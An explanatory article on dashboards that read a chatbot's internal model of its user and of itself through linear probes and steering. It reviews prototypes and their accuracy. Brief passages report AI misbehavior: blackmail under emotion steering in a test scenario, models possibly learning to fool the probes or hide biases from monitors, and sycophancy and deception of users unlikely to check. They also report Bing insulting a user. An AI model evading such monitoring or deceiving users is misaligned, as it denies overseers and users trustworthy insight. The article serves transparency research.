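# Dashboards that show a chatbot's internal model of the user and of itself

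## What a dashboard for a chatbot's internal state is, and why it was proposed

A dashboard for a chatbot is a display beside the conversation that shows values from the network's internal state. For example, if someone is chatting about a story they are writing, a panel to the left of the chat might read "user: adult, 70%" and "mode: fiction". Separate software, rather than the chatbot, computes both from the numbers inside the network and updates them as the conversation goes on.

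The line about the adult is a reading of the user model, which is what the network internally represents about the person it is talking to, such as their age, expertise or mood. "Mode: fiction" is a reading of the system model, which is what the network represents about its own role, traits, intent or mode of speaking. *The System Model and the User Model*, by the Harvard computer scientists Viégas and Wattenberg (2023), introduced both terms and proposed that chatbots should come with such a panel. An edited version, *Dashboards for AI* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025), appeared in *The Bridge*, the magazine of the US National Academy of Engineering. It adds that the term "system model" implies no consciousness, only that the network has an internal model of its own likely behavior.

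According to Weaver's *Inside the Black Box* (2025), the idea for the dashboard began when Fernanda Viégas, a native Portuguese speaker, asked ChatGPT in Portuguese what to wear to a fancy work event. ChatGPT recommended a suit and addressed her as a man. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to feminine forms. She probably wouldn't have noticed this in English, since English speakers can address someone without choosing a gender. She and Martin Wattenberg wondered whether the network held an internal value for the user's gender that had just flipped, and what other values it might hold. The exchange can't settle that, as they acknowledge, because any program with good enough statistics about which words follow which would also produce feminine forms after the word "dress". Finding out whether the network holds such a value requires looking inside it.

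### Where a reading comes from

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a series of steps called layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for that token. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model from Meta, each list has 5,120 numbers. Engineers did not assign meanings to these numbers, and a single one usually contributes to many concepts.

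A list of numbers is a point in a space, and a concept may correspond to a direction in that space. The farther a point lies along the direction, the more strongly the network represents the concept. Suppose the list has only two numbers, and a researcher feeds the network many conversations, half with adults and half with children, and records the two activations at the last token of each. The adults' points tend to have a large first number and a small second one, and the children's points the reverse. The direction from the children's points to the adults' is then (1, −1), because the first number increases and the second decreases.

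A linear probe is a classifier that learns such a direction from labelled examples. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and uses the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) to squeeze the sum into a value between 0 and 1. For a new message with activations (1.85, 1.00), the weights 1 and −1 give 1.85 − 1.00 = 0.85. The function turns 0.85 into 0.70, and the panel shows "adult, 70%".

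If the user is in fact eleven years old, the wrong age on the panel has two possible causes, which look the same on the screen. The network may represent the child as an adult, in which case the panel is showing a real mistake inside the chatbot, as intended. Or the network may represent the age correctly and the probe has misread it.

A probe only reads a model's activations, while steering changes the model's behavior by adding a vector to them as the network runs. It replaces x with x + N·v, where v is the direction and N sets the strength. In the toy example, adding 2 × (1, −1) moves the point to (3.85, −1.00), and the probe's output rises to 0.99. The effect on the reply matters more than the change in the probe's output. If later layers use that direction, the chatbot will now write as it would for an adult. If the reply stays the same, the probe may have picked up a correlation that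 plays no part in producing the answer. Steering can therefore serve both as a dashboard control and as a test of whether the dashboard's readings reflect something the chatbot uses to produce its replies.

### The argument for showing it

The 2023 essay is exploratory, and its case is spread over several sections. Put as premises, it goes roughly like this:

Premise 1: Neural networks contain interpretable models of parts of the world they deal with.

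Premise 2: Simplified readings of these models help people use the system, as a speedometer helps a driver.

Premise 3: The text of the conversation may not convey the same information.

A chatbot should have a live display of its internal models next to the conversation. The models most likely to be worth displaying in every application are its model of the user (the user model) and its model of itself (the system model).

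Viégas and Wattenberg call the claim about internal models the world model hypothesis. It holds that the most important features of a network's behavior can be traced to an interpretable model inside it, which represents some part of the world the network deals with. Their main reason for believing it is that researchers who look for interpretable representations often find them. Vision networks have individual neurons that respond to curves, lamps or floppy ears. A language model trained only on transcripts of the board game Othello represented the state of the board, although no one had shown it a board or told it the rules. These cases are encouraging, but an Othello board is much smaller and better defined than a person asking for advice.

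Viégas and Wattenberg cite an opposing view from the linguist Emily Bender and her co-authors, that a language model is a "haphazard" collection of statistics with no tidy model underneath to display. They call this view plausible and don't regard the question as settled, but they reply that a dashboard doesn't need the strongest form of the hypothesis. A typical network may well combine some interpretable models with a mass of memorized statistics that no one can decipher, and the interpretable part could be useful by itself.

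This retreat is reasonable, but it changes what a designer can claim for a dashboard. If tidy models produced all of a network's important behavior, a dashboard could aim to summarize the system's state. With partial models, the designer has to justify each reading separately, for example by showing that the network represents age and that this representation affects its replies. Even if every reading is well founded, the dashboard can leave out whatever determined a particular answer, and the user has no way to tell. By 2025 there was more evidence for partial models. Viégas and Wattenberg could point to representations of many individual properties that researchers had found and, in many cases, used to control the output predictably. The method has also spread to larger systems. In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models*, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025) extracted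 linear representations of general concepts from large language models, vision-language models and reasoning models.

The case that a dashboard would be useful rests mostly on analogy. Cars have gas gauges and ovens have thermometers, though few drivers or cooks could explain the machinery behind either. In Harvard Magazine's *A Dashboard for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Viégas makes the same point about washing machines and toasters. The example closest to AI is a Tesla's touchscreen, which shows the lanes, cars and pedestrians that the car's software has inferred from its sensors. At a stop light, the cars on the screen sometimes flicker or jump between lanes. Viégas and Wattenberg consider this an advantage because it reminds the driver that the software's picture of the road is imperfect. The 2025 article adds an example from aviation, where the artificial horizon and the altimeter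 made aircraft safer and easier to control in the early twentieth century. It also argues that speed limits work because cars have speedometers, and that regulating chatbots might likewise require agreed instruments before anyone can agree on limits.

The analogy is imperfect because Tesla's engineers built the model of the road on purpose and a fuel gauge measures a well-defined quantity, whereas no one designed a chatbot's representation of its user. Viégas and Wattenberg acknowledge this difference but argue that networks contain such models anyway, so the comparison depends on that claim, the world model hypothesis, being right. The analogy does support the more modest point that a reading can be useful without being precise. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), who built the first working prototype, note in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* that early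 gas gauges swung wildly as the car moved but still showed whether there was any fuel left.

The 2023 essay argues that a dashboard would be useful even though users can ask a chatbot questions, and language can express anything. It offers another analogy, to people in conversation, who rely on words but also on cues such as a smile or a nervous drumming of the fingers. The essay allows that asking a chatbot the right questions might provide some of the same information as a dashboard. Chen and colleagues are more pessimistic, citing evidence that language models describe their own reasoning unreliably and often give explanations that are convincing but wrong.

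The researchers' own experiments provide a better argument for a dashboard than the smile. When they asked their chatbot about transport to Hawaii, it suggested both direct and connecting flights. They then used steering to set its internal representation of the user to low socioeconomic status and asked again. This time it said no direct flights were available. A traveler who saw only the second answer would have no sign that the chatbot might answer someone else differently, and a follow-up question about flights might not reveal it. Because the researchers set the value by hand, the example shows that the representation can change an answer, but not how often it does so in ordinary use.

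A related argument concerns the chatbot's own conduct. Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, point out that a model may give in to a user's bias at the expense of accuracy, with no sign of it in the text. Flattery is much harder to spot when the reply leaves out a fact than when it offers a compliment. They present this as an illustration, not a measured case.

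Viégas and Wattenberg also consider two ways a display could backfire. First, a malicious user who wants harmful output could watch the panel to learn faster which messages push the network into a bad state. They accept this risk and compare the display to a speedometer, which is worth having even though it tempts some drivers to find out how fast the car will go. Second, a system that works against its users could learn to fool the software that reads it. They respond that the readings give people information the system itself may not be able to use, and they suggest a social norm against telling a robot its own emotions. This response seems weak, because a norm among users would do little if developers trained a network until its readings looked good. The network could then learn to produce good readings without behaving well. Weaver reports that participants at a 2025 workshop on the prototype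 had a similar concern, that models might begin to hide their biases once they came under scrutiny.

### Earlier displays of what a system has inferred

Software that shows people what it has inferred about them is older than chatbots. Google's "Why This Ad" feature explains in very general terms why a person is seeing an ad, and the music service Pandora can describe the features of songs it predicts a listener will like. Viégas and Wattenberg see these as a proof of concept for a chatbot dashboard. Unlike the proposed dashboard, these systems generally give explanations on request, not in real time, and rely on features that people defined in advance.

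Educational software offers a closer precedent, which the essay leaves out. A tutoring program keeps a model of what the student understands to adapt its lessons, and *Open Learner Models as Drivers for Metacognitive Processes* (Bull and Kay, 2013) describes opening that model to the student. *AI in Education needs interpretable machine learning* (2018) sorts these open learner models by how much the student can do with them. Some only let the student view the program's assessment, while others let the student dispute it and try to change it by answering targeted questions, or overwrite it at will.

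There is some evidence that this helps. According to *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), a preliminary evaluation of a job interview coaching program suggested that seeing the model improved people's self-perception and interview skills. A study of an algebra tutor that trains students to assess themselves also found a positive effect. The same review also reports an observation it calls anecdotal, that students trusted a tutor that showed its model of them more when they could not change its assessment. Designers of chatbot dashboards have mostly assumed that users want control, so the observation deserves a proper test.

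A tutoring program stores its estimate of a student's algebra skills in a variable that a programmer created and named, so the estimate is easy to display. A chatbot has no variable called "user's age". The precedents suggest that people can use such a display, but they have no bearing on whether anyone can find the values in a neural network.

### From an essay to working prototypes

On that question the authors had little to offer in 2023. They wrote that they had run no user studies and had found no specific evidence of a user model or a system model in any large system. Several groups have built displays since then:

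- TalkTuner, the 2024 prototype by Chen and colleagues, shows how a chatbot represents the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets the user change the values.
- An interface from the MIT Media Lab, by Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, predicts a chatbot's traits from its system prompt, the instructions it receives before the conversation starts.
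- The same group's interface of 2026 displays six traits, among them empathy and sycophancy, and updates them at every turn, meaning each user message together with the reply to it.
- Neuronpedia's *Assistant Axis* (2026), a public demonstration that the interpretability platform made with Anthropic, places a chatbot on a scale from "Role-Play" to "Assistant" while a visitor talks to it.
- Guide Labs' *Introducing Clarity* announced a commercial chat product in June 2026 with a panel that lists the concepts behind each part of the output; the description is the company's own.

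TalkTuner, the two MIT interfaces and the Neuronpedia demonstration all run on versions of Llama, Meta's family of openly available models. Their builders needed access to the network's activations while it was running, but someone who uses a chatbot through a company's website ordinarily gets only text. Viégas and Wattenberg foresaw this obstacle in 2023 and suggested that providers return data on the internal state along with the text, so that outside developers could build the displays.

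## The model of the user and the model of the system: what each contains

TalkTuner displays only a user model, and the two MIT interfaces display only a system model. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (Huang, Yeh and colleagues, 2026) sorts them the same way, with TalkTuner under "user information" and the MIT interfaces under "behavior". This division is easy to apply to a user's age or to whether the chatbot is writing fiction, but harder to apply to flattery or hostility, which involve both parties. A designer who assigns either one to the wrong model will mislead people about its source.

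### Definitions and contents

Viégas and Wattenberg define the user model only briefly. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives a testable definition, in which the user model consists of features in the activations that correlate with an attribute of the user and cause the replies to change with it. For example, if someone mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the exchange rate with the dollar, a chatbot that gives the rate against the euro is treating the person as French.

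The user model consists of what the network represents about the user, whether or not it is true, so it can contain "French" when the person is a tourist from Ohio. Choi and colleagues therefore check a reading against the chatbot's later behavior. They continue the conversation with questions such as where to renew a driver's license, and a second language model judges which nationality the answers assume. They concede that passing such tests doesn't identify one representation as the true one, and that there may not be a true one. "User: French" on a panel is best read as a claim that the chatbot will answer as it would answer a French person.

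Viégas and Wattenberg put age, gender, location and nationality in the user model, along with a programmer's skill, the user's mental state and the system's judgment of the user. Later work adds attitudes and aims. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies 13 attributes in three open models, including how much the user trusts AI and whether they are seeking the truth. When the researchers changed the intent that a model attributed to the user, the model became more or less likely to refuse the same harmful request.

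The system model in the 2023 essay covers whether the network is producing fiction or nonfiction, what it is trying to communicate, and whether it is being helpful or deceptive. It may also cover how well the network can assess its own knowledge, and variables that play a role "analogous to emotions". The MIT interfaces add personality traits such as empathy.

Some evidence now supports the emotion-like variables. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports directions for 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Steering the model toward "desperate" made it resort to blackmail more often in a test scenario that gave it the chance. The paper calls these states functional emotions and says that they imply no subjective experience. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg, 2026) argues that even the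 term "functional emotions" goes too far, because the representations change the output but don't reorganize attention, decision speed and motivation the way emotions do in animals. A dashboard line reading "desperate" should therefore be taken to mean only that a concept of desperation is influencing the text.

Viégas and Wattenberg are similarly cautious in using the term "system model". They avoid "self-model" because it suggests consciousness. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of the features inside Claude 3 Sonnet, contains a finding that could be misread in this way. Among the features connected with the model's representation of itself, it reports one for an AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. The paper warns that an active feature of this kind doesn't show that the model is self-aware or has malicious goals. It may only reflect the stories about AI in the training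 data.

Viégas and Wattenberg deliberately leave their definition loose, which makes it unclear what belongs in each model. They first describe the system model as the network's model of itself, and later as "any feature that relates to macroscopic aspects of the system's behavior". Taken literally, the later wording would put the user's gender in the system model, because it affects the chatbot's clothing advice. They also count a programmer's experience as part of the user model in one place and as part of a separate "domain-specific" model in another.

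A better test is to ask what kind of fact would show the value to be wrong. The value belongs to the user model if that would be a fact about the person, such as their date of birth, and to the system model if it would be a fact about the chatbot's answers or how it produces them. If a network classifies a child as an adult, the child's real age shows the value to be wrong, so the value goes on the user panel even though the error is the network's.

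### What else people call a model or a profile

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot about the dose of a drug. Of the items below, only the user model and the system model belong on a dashboard.

| | Where it is | In the nurse's conversation |
|---|---|---|
| User model | The network's activations | The network represents her as medically trained |
| System model | The network's activations | The network represents its reply as factual |
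| The user's mental model of the chatbot | The nurse's mind | She assumes it follows her hospital's guidelines |
| Stored memory or profile | Text that software saved earlier | "The user is a nurse" |
| System prompt | Text that the operator wrote in advance | "You assist hospital staff" |

A dashboard is supposed to improve the nurse's mental model. If the dashboard showed her that the chatbot took her for a patient, she would understand why its answer was so vague.

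Stored memory is the easiest to mistake for the user model, partly because researchers use similar names for both. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) uses "hidden user model" for whatever a system assembles from information it has kept about someone. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) includes a prompt that has a language model list a user's attributes, each with a reason and a confidence between 0 and 1, and reserves 0.9 and above for attributes that are explicit or very clear. The language model writes these scores by following a rubric, and they needn't match anything in the activations of the chatbot that later reads the resulting profile, even though they look much like dashboard readings.

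A system prompt can also describe the user. *User awareness in frontier models* gives an example that states the user's name, pronouns and employer. The prompt is an input, and the user model is what the network infers from it. Choi and colleagues wrote system prompts such as "The user is a mother of 2 children", from which a network should infer that the user is a woman. They had to discard the cases in which the replies didn't match the intended attribute, so the text of a prompt is an unreliable guide to the user model. It is also an unreliable guide to the system model, because an instruction to "be honest" doesn't by itself make the chatbot honest.

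Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want or feel. It overlaps with the user model, but the user model also includes facts that aren't mental states, such as age and nationality. Viégas and Wattenberg expect such down-to-earth facts to be critical. Theory of mind also extends to people who aren't in the conversation. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog gives the example of a story in which David must choose between helping his friend Linda with a reference and protecting his own ambitions. A network that continues the story has to model what both characters want, but their desires don't belong on the user panel.

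### The Portuguese and Bing examples

The user model includes the user's gender, the value that may have switched when Viégas mentioned a dress to ChatGPT. She and Wattenberg suspect that the network represents the user's gender in every language, including English. An English speaker can see which gender the chatbot has assigned them by telling it their name and asking it to write about them in the third person.

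The masculine forms are weak evidence that ChatGPT modeled her as a man, because Portuguese also uses them for people of unknown gender. The suit is better evidence because it isn't explained by grammar, but it may have been a default rather than an inference about her. When Choi and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 for a story about the user, the character was almost always female.

The switch after "dress" also raises doubt about whether a reading describes the user or only the user's words. Viégas asked the same question in a 2024 talk about a reading of "wealthy", using the message "I own a Rolls-Royce car!" If a man mentions a dress that his daughter will wear, his gender in the user model should stay the same. Gender belongs on the user panel because a fact about the user can show it to be wrong. If a designer listed it under the system as "form of address: masculine", the user would take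 it for a matter of style and might not suspect that it had also affected the clothing advice.

In a widely reported conversation in February 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot told a user, "You have been wrong, confused, and rude," and "You have not been a good user." It then said of itself, "I have been right, clear, and polite. I have been a good Bing." Viégas and Wattenberg conjecture that the statements about the user drew on a user model that contains a judgment of the person, and that the statements about Bing drew on a system model.

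The wording also allows a simpler explanation. The adjectives come in opposite pairs (wrong and right, confused and clear, rude and polite), so the network could have produced both parts from a single representation of a quarrel with one side at fault. The transcript can't show whether the network had one model or two.

The example also shows why the loose definition of the system model matters. Bing called itself polite while it was insulting someone. If the system model is only the network's model of itself, the panel might have accurately shown "good chatbot" and given no warning. The panel could have shown hostility if the system model also includes any feature that shapes the chatbot's conduct. Viégas and Wattenberg want a warning when a chatbot's behavior would justify the sentence "I have been a bad chatbot", which requires the loose definition.

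### Whether networks keep the two apart

Sofroniew and colleagues tested this for emotions. They had a model write dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, and gave each speaker a random emotion, so an excited human might talk to a melancholy assistant. For every emotion, they computed four directions from Claude's activations: two for the human's emotion, during the human's turns and during the assistant's turns, and two for the assistant's emotion, during the same turns.

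The direction for the human's sadness while the human was speaking was nearly at right angles to the direction for the human's sadness while the assistant was speaking. These two directions should have been similar if Claude kept one emotional model of the user and another of itself. Instead, the first closely resembled the direction for the assistant's sadness while the assistant was speaking. The researchers found the same pattern when they renamed the speakers "Person 1" and "Person 2".

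Claude separates the two parties as the present speaker and the other speaker, rather than as the user and the chatbot. In eight prompts where the user's emotion should differ from the chatbot's, the emotion readings at the end of the user's message and just before the reply were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.11). A dashboard can use these directions, but it has to keep track of whose turn it is, because the same "sad" direction can describe the user in one message and the chatbot in the next.

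Even that isn't always enough. In one prompt, a user says they feel great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. When Sofroniew and colleagues raised the dose in the prompt from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, the "terrified" direction became more active during the user's message. The user had expressed no terror, and the researchers interpret the activity as the model's assessment of the situation. A panel that attributed this activity to the user would wrongly show them as terrified.

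The researchers also searched for a lasting emotional state belonging to one speaker. A classifier trained on dialogues in which speakers expressed, hid or didn't mention their emotions did much better than chance on similar dialogues. But on ordinary documents, the passages it scored highest had little emotional content, so they suspect it had learned quirks of its training data. If a lasting state exists, the network may store it in a form a linear probe can't read, or retrieve it from earlier tokens when needed.

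*Do bots feel bad?* (2026) concludes from this study that language models don't appear to have a privileged way of encoding their own emotional state. It does not rule out that a mechanism outside these directions marks an emotion as the model's own, and it notes that humans probably also process their own and others' emotions in overlapping ways.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the chatbot's default Assistant persona to a particular direction in activation space. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports that a model could distinguish its own writing from that of humans and other models after a sentence or two. The farther another persona was from the Assistant in activation space, the less often the model classified that persona's text as its own (r = −0.88). For the model of the user, Chen, Wu and colleagues found directions for key user attributes in several open models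 in *What Kind of User Are You?* (2025).

These results support the view that a network has a distinct representation of the Assistant role and that attributes of the user can be read from it. They don't establish that the network represents its own honesty, for example, separately from the honesty it attributes to the user. The emotion directions in Claude don't fit the assumption of a fixed user model and a fixed system model, so the dashboard's software has to separate the user from the system.

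### Hard cases

Sycophancy is a tendency of the chatbot, but it can depend on what the network infers about the user. Viégas and Wattenberg discuss it under the user model, while Karny and colleagues display it as one of the chatbot's traits. In *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026), Cheng, Sieh and colleagues asked language models to state their assumptions about people who wanted personal advice or described a conflict. The most common two-word phrase was "seeking validation". The researchers then trained probes to find such assumptions in the activations, and they could reduce sycophancy by steering along the resulting directions.

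The dashboard should show sycophancy on the system panel and "seeks validation" on the user panel. If it showed only sycophancy, users would think that the chatbot flatters everyone, and wouldn't know that the way they asked may have set it off. Users who saw only "seeks validation" would think they had asked for flattery. Often they hadn't, since people in the study expected objective information more often from an AI than from a person asked the same question. Users also can't reliably infer one value from the other. Cheng and colleagues expected that steering the chatbot to assume a user wants objectivity would reduce sycophancy, but it increased it.

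Viégas and Wattenberg put a chatbot's negative judgment of the user in the user model and want the dashboard to highlight it, as a car's dashboard does with low fuel. By the test above, they put it in the right place, since "the user is rude" is a claim about the person. Hostility in the reply, which may follow from that judgment, belongs on the system panel because it describes the chatbot.

Criticism or a bad request doesn't always lead to a hostile reply. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' prompts, the user calls Claude's last response a waste of time, and Claude answers that it appreciates the directness. In another example, the "anger" direction is active while Claude considers a request to increase spending among young, lower-income players of a game with gambling-like features. Claude refuses and offers other help. If the panel had labelled Claude "hostile" because of its view of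 the request, the user would have wrongly expected abuse. It would be worse to make the opposite mistake and show Bing's user only "user: rude", because the user might have apologized to a chatbot that was malfunctioning.

The system panel should show role-play on two lines, one for the mode and one for the character. If a user asks a chatbot to play a cruel landlord so they can practice negotiating, the panel should show "mode: playing a character" and "character: cruel". Without the mode, the user could conclude that the chatbot itself had become hostile. If the panel showed only "fiction", they might dismiss a real change in its behavior as part of the role-play.

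Such changes can occur without any request for role-play. *Many Are My Names* (2026) describes a theatrical mode that sometimes starts when a user expresses strong emotion to the ordinary Assistant. Google's Gemma entered it immediately, while Llama entered it gradually over several turns. The paper also finds that role-played characters share features with the Assistant, and Sofroniew and colleagues suggest thinking of the Assistant itself as a character that the network is writing. If so, the chatbot's "own" traits are those of its default character, and the panel should identify which character it describes. Users play characters too. When an adult writes dialogue for a child, "child" describes the character, and showing it as the user's age would suggest that the chatbot had misjudged the user.

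A network may also represent what the user believes about the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot has written some code but never run it, and the network represents the user as believing the code was tested. This belief belongs on the user panel because it is the user's, even though it is about the chatbot. If the system panel showed "code tested: yes", it would seem to confirm the user's mistake, and the user would have reason to trust it.

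Researchers already study related values. Holmov and colleagues include the user's trust in AI among the attributes they study. Cheng and colleagues measure whether a model assumes that the user has more information about a situation than the model has. This assumption compares the user with the model, so a fact about either could show it to be wrong. A clear display would therefore put the user's knowledge and the model's knowledge on separate lines.

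The case matters because of deception. *Language Models Model Us* argues that an AI system needs a strong model of its listener's beliefs to sustain a sophisticated deception, since the listener will stop trusting it if it makes a claim they find unbelievable. Choi and colleagues warn that a model that tracks what users know may give wrong answers to those unlikely to check. In the code example, the clearest warning would be "believes the code was tested" on the user panel next to "code not tested" on the system panel. Neither TalkTuner nor the MIT interfaces can show such a mismatch, because each displays only one of the two models.

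## Reading the user model from activations

A panel can show "believes the code was tested" only if someone can read that value from the network. In 2024, TalkTuner read four simpler attributes from LLaMa2Chat-13B, a 2023 model. Its linear probes classified synthetic users almost perfectly but real people much less accurately. Later studies help explain this gap, and some use other methods instead of probes.

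### The training conversations

Real conversations with users of known age or education were scarce, so Chen and colleagues used GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat to play users with an assigned attribute. This produced 13,900 conversations of about 7.5 turns each, and they used GPT-4 to check that the conversations matched the assigned attributes.

The panel shows age as child, adolescent, adult or older adult; gender as male or female; education as some schooling, high school, or college and beyond; and socioeconomic status as lower, middle or upper. Gender originally had a third value, non-binary, and without it the panel can only mislabel non-binary users as male or female. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, Chen and colleagues explain that they removed the value because the generated conversations and the resulting classifiers confused non-binary identity with sexual orientation.

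Role-play provides labels with little effort, but it also makes the task easier than it is in real life. A language model told to play a child will usually make the child's age obvious, and GPT-4 can confirm a label only if the text reveals it. A real eleven-year-old who wants help with fractions may write nothing that an adult wouldn't.

### From activations to a percentage

To read the user's age, TalkTuner appends "I think the age of this user is" to the conversation so far and runs the text through the network. It then records the last token's activations from the residual stream, a running list of 5,120 numbers to which each layer adds its results.

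The last token is a good place to look because a token's activations can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The appended sentence also helps because the next word should be an age, so the network needs information about the user's age at that point. However, the reading shows what the network computes when it is about to describe the user, which may differ from what it computes when it is about to recommend a flight. For steering, Chen and colleagues trained separate probes that read the end of the user's own message.

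TalkTuner has one reading probe for each value, which separates that value from the others of the same attribute. Each probe computes

p = σ(⟨x, θ⟩),

where x is the list of activations and θ is the probe's list of weights. This is the same calculation as in the earlier two-number example, with ⟨x, θ⟩ standing for the sum of the products.

Here is an invented example with three activations instead of 5,120. Suppose the appended sentence is about education and the last token has activations x = (2.0, −1.0, 0.5).

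| Probe | Weights θ | ⟨x, θ⟩ | Panel shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| College and beyond | (0.8, −0.4, 0.6) | 1.6 + 0.4 + 0.3 = 2.3 | 91% |
| High school | (−0.3, 0.5, 0.4) | −0.6 − 0.5 + 0.2 = −0.9 | 29% |
| Some schooling | (−0.9, 0.6, −0.2) | −1.8 − 0.6 − 0.1 = −2.5 | 8% |

The percentages add up to 128% because each probe makes its own yes-or-no classification, independently of the other two.

Training sets the weights. Suppose this conversation is labeled "some schooling", so the third probe should have produced 1 but produced 0.08. A training step multiplies the error by the activations and adds a small multiple of the result to the weights. With a step size of 0.1, the new weights are θ + 0.1 × (1 − 0.08) × x, or about (−0.72, 0.51, −0.15). The same activations now give 12% instead of 8%. After many steps over thousands of conversations, the weights point in the direction that best separates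 users with some schooling from the rest.

### What the accuracy on synthetic users shows

On synthetic conversations outside the training set, the probes for the four attributes were 94% to 98% accurate. This accuracy doesn't prove that the network represents its users, because a probe could also reach such scores by picking up the words in the conversation, which the activations inevitably carry. Viégas raised this possibility with her Rolls-Royce example.

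Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested it by training a classifier on TalkTuner's released conversations. The classifier uses no language model and only counts words, pairs of words and short sequences of letters. The table compares its accuracy with that of TalkTuner's reading probes and of always guessing the most common value. For the last column, Garg trained the classifier on users played by GPT-3.5 and tested it on users played by LLaMa2Chat. The released data has no LLaMa2Chat conversations for education.

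| Attribute | Most common value | TalkTuner's probes | Word counts | Word counts, new role-player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 88% |
| Gender | 50% | 94% | 92% | 76% |
| Education | 33% | 96% | 97% | – |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 97% | 96% | 90% |

Counting words predicts a user's attributes about as well as probing the network's activations. It works equally well on the user's messages alone, so the clues are in what the role-played users write. Garg calls the word-count score the floor, and the gap between it and the highest possible score the headroom. For gender, the headroom is 8 points, and the probe scores 2 points above the floor. That margin is too small to show whether the network has a user model. To find out, researchers would need conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute.

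The Othello experiment, one of the main examples behind the idea of a dashboard, does better on the same test. A classifier that uses who placed each disc, but ignores later color changes, gets 81% of the squares right. A linear probe on the Othello network gets 99% when it classifies discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. The network must therefore compute something that isn't directly given in the list of moves. TalkTuner's accuracy figures don't provide comparable evidence.

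Garg concludes from the last column that part of what the classifier learned was the writing style of GPT-3.5. That is plausible for age and socioeconomic status, where a classifier trained on users played by LLaMa2Chat does 5 to 7 points better. For gender it does only one point better (77%), so most of the drop seems to have another cause. LLaMa2Chat may have played men and women less distinctly than GPT-3.5 did.

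Style can also come from the user. *It's How You Ask* (2026) trained probes on Llama-3.2-3B to identify which of two gender-associated writing styles a message used, and whether the name at the end was a man's or a woman's. The probes identified the style with 98.8% accuracy but the gender of the name with only 71.7%. If this holds for other models, a dashboard could easily show "male" for a woman who writes in a style more common among men, even if she signs her name.

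### What happened with real people

When Chen and colleagues tested TalkTuner with study participants, its readings of age, gender and education were right 78% of the time after six turns. Averaged over all turns, they were right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. The 78% may overstate the probes' accuracy. If nearly all the participants were adults, as in most university studies, a panel that always showed "adult" would have got almost every age right.

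Part of the drop probably comes from conversations that reveal little about the user. Someone who asks for a recipe may reveal nothing about their education, especially in the first turn or two. The lower averages over all turns fit this explanation. The probes may also have learned how GPT-3.5 imitates an older woman, which may differ from how older women write.

The group's 2025 follow-up is more encouraging. Chen and colleagues took probes trained on the synthetic conversations and tested them on Reddit comments whose writers had reported their own gender. Without further training, the probes were right 89.5% of the time, so they learned something from the synthetic data that carries over to real writing. Reddit comments differ from requests to a chatbot, though. People on Reddit often talk about themselves, and some mention their gender outright, so a baseline that uses only word counts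 would be useful here too.

Results on real chatbot conversations are much weaker. Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (*Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, 2026) trained linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, using two datasets whose participants had described themselves. One, PRISM, has 8,011 conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. The other has 26,521 English conversations with people in India and the United States, about three quarters of which began with a ready-made opening message.

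They scored the probes by macro F1. For each group, this measure combines the share of the probe's guesses that were right with the share of the group's members that it found. The results are averaged over the groups, so a probe can't do well by ignoring the small ones. The best probes scored about 40 out of 100 when they had to choose among all the groups. They scored about 70 on balanced data with only two groups, where guessing would give about 50. The probes beat simple baselines in some of the later layers, except for Gemma's readings of education on PRISM. Neplenbroek and colleagues conclude that the models don't clearly represent these attributes in a linear form.

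A weak result of this kind can mean that the network has no user model, or that the conversation contains too little information for anyone to form one. The researchers asked Kimi K2.6, a large open model, to guess the attributes of PRISM's users, to see how much a stronger model could infer from the text. It got gender right 59% of the time, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common value, and English proficiency 70% of the time, compared with 59%. For the other five attributes it did no better than always guessing the most common value, and for education it did far worse (33% against 60%). Its thinking mode was off, so this isn't the best it could do. Still, many of these conversations seem to reveal little about the person, which limits what any probe could recover from the network.

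Kimi also guessed "male" too often. A similar default in LLaMa2Chat or its probes would help explain why TalkTuner was less accurate for women, since the panel would show "male" when the text contained no clue to the user's gender.

A panel should be able to show that there isn't enough information, but TalkTuner's training data had no category for this. *Reading Between the Prompts* (2025) uses a similar appended sentence but gives each probe a "no information" class alongside the attribute's possible values. It also adds race to the attributes. The users in its experiments introduce themselves, so it is still unclear how well the "no information" class works in ordinary conversation, where most users would probably belong in it at first.

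### The user's true attributes and the network's beliefs

TalkTuner's accuracy on participants is the share of readings that matched the person, not the share that matched LLaMa2Chat's internal representation of the person. If LLaMa2Chat represented a woman as male, a reading of "male" was correct about the model but counted as an error.

In role-played conversations, the clues are so strong that the network's model of the user is unlikely to be wrong. With real users, the model can differ from the truth, so the choice of training labels matters. A probe trained on people's true gender learns whatever in the activations predicts gender, whether or not the network treats the user accordingly.

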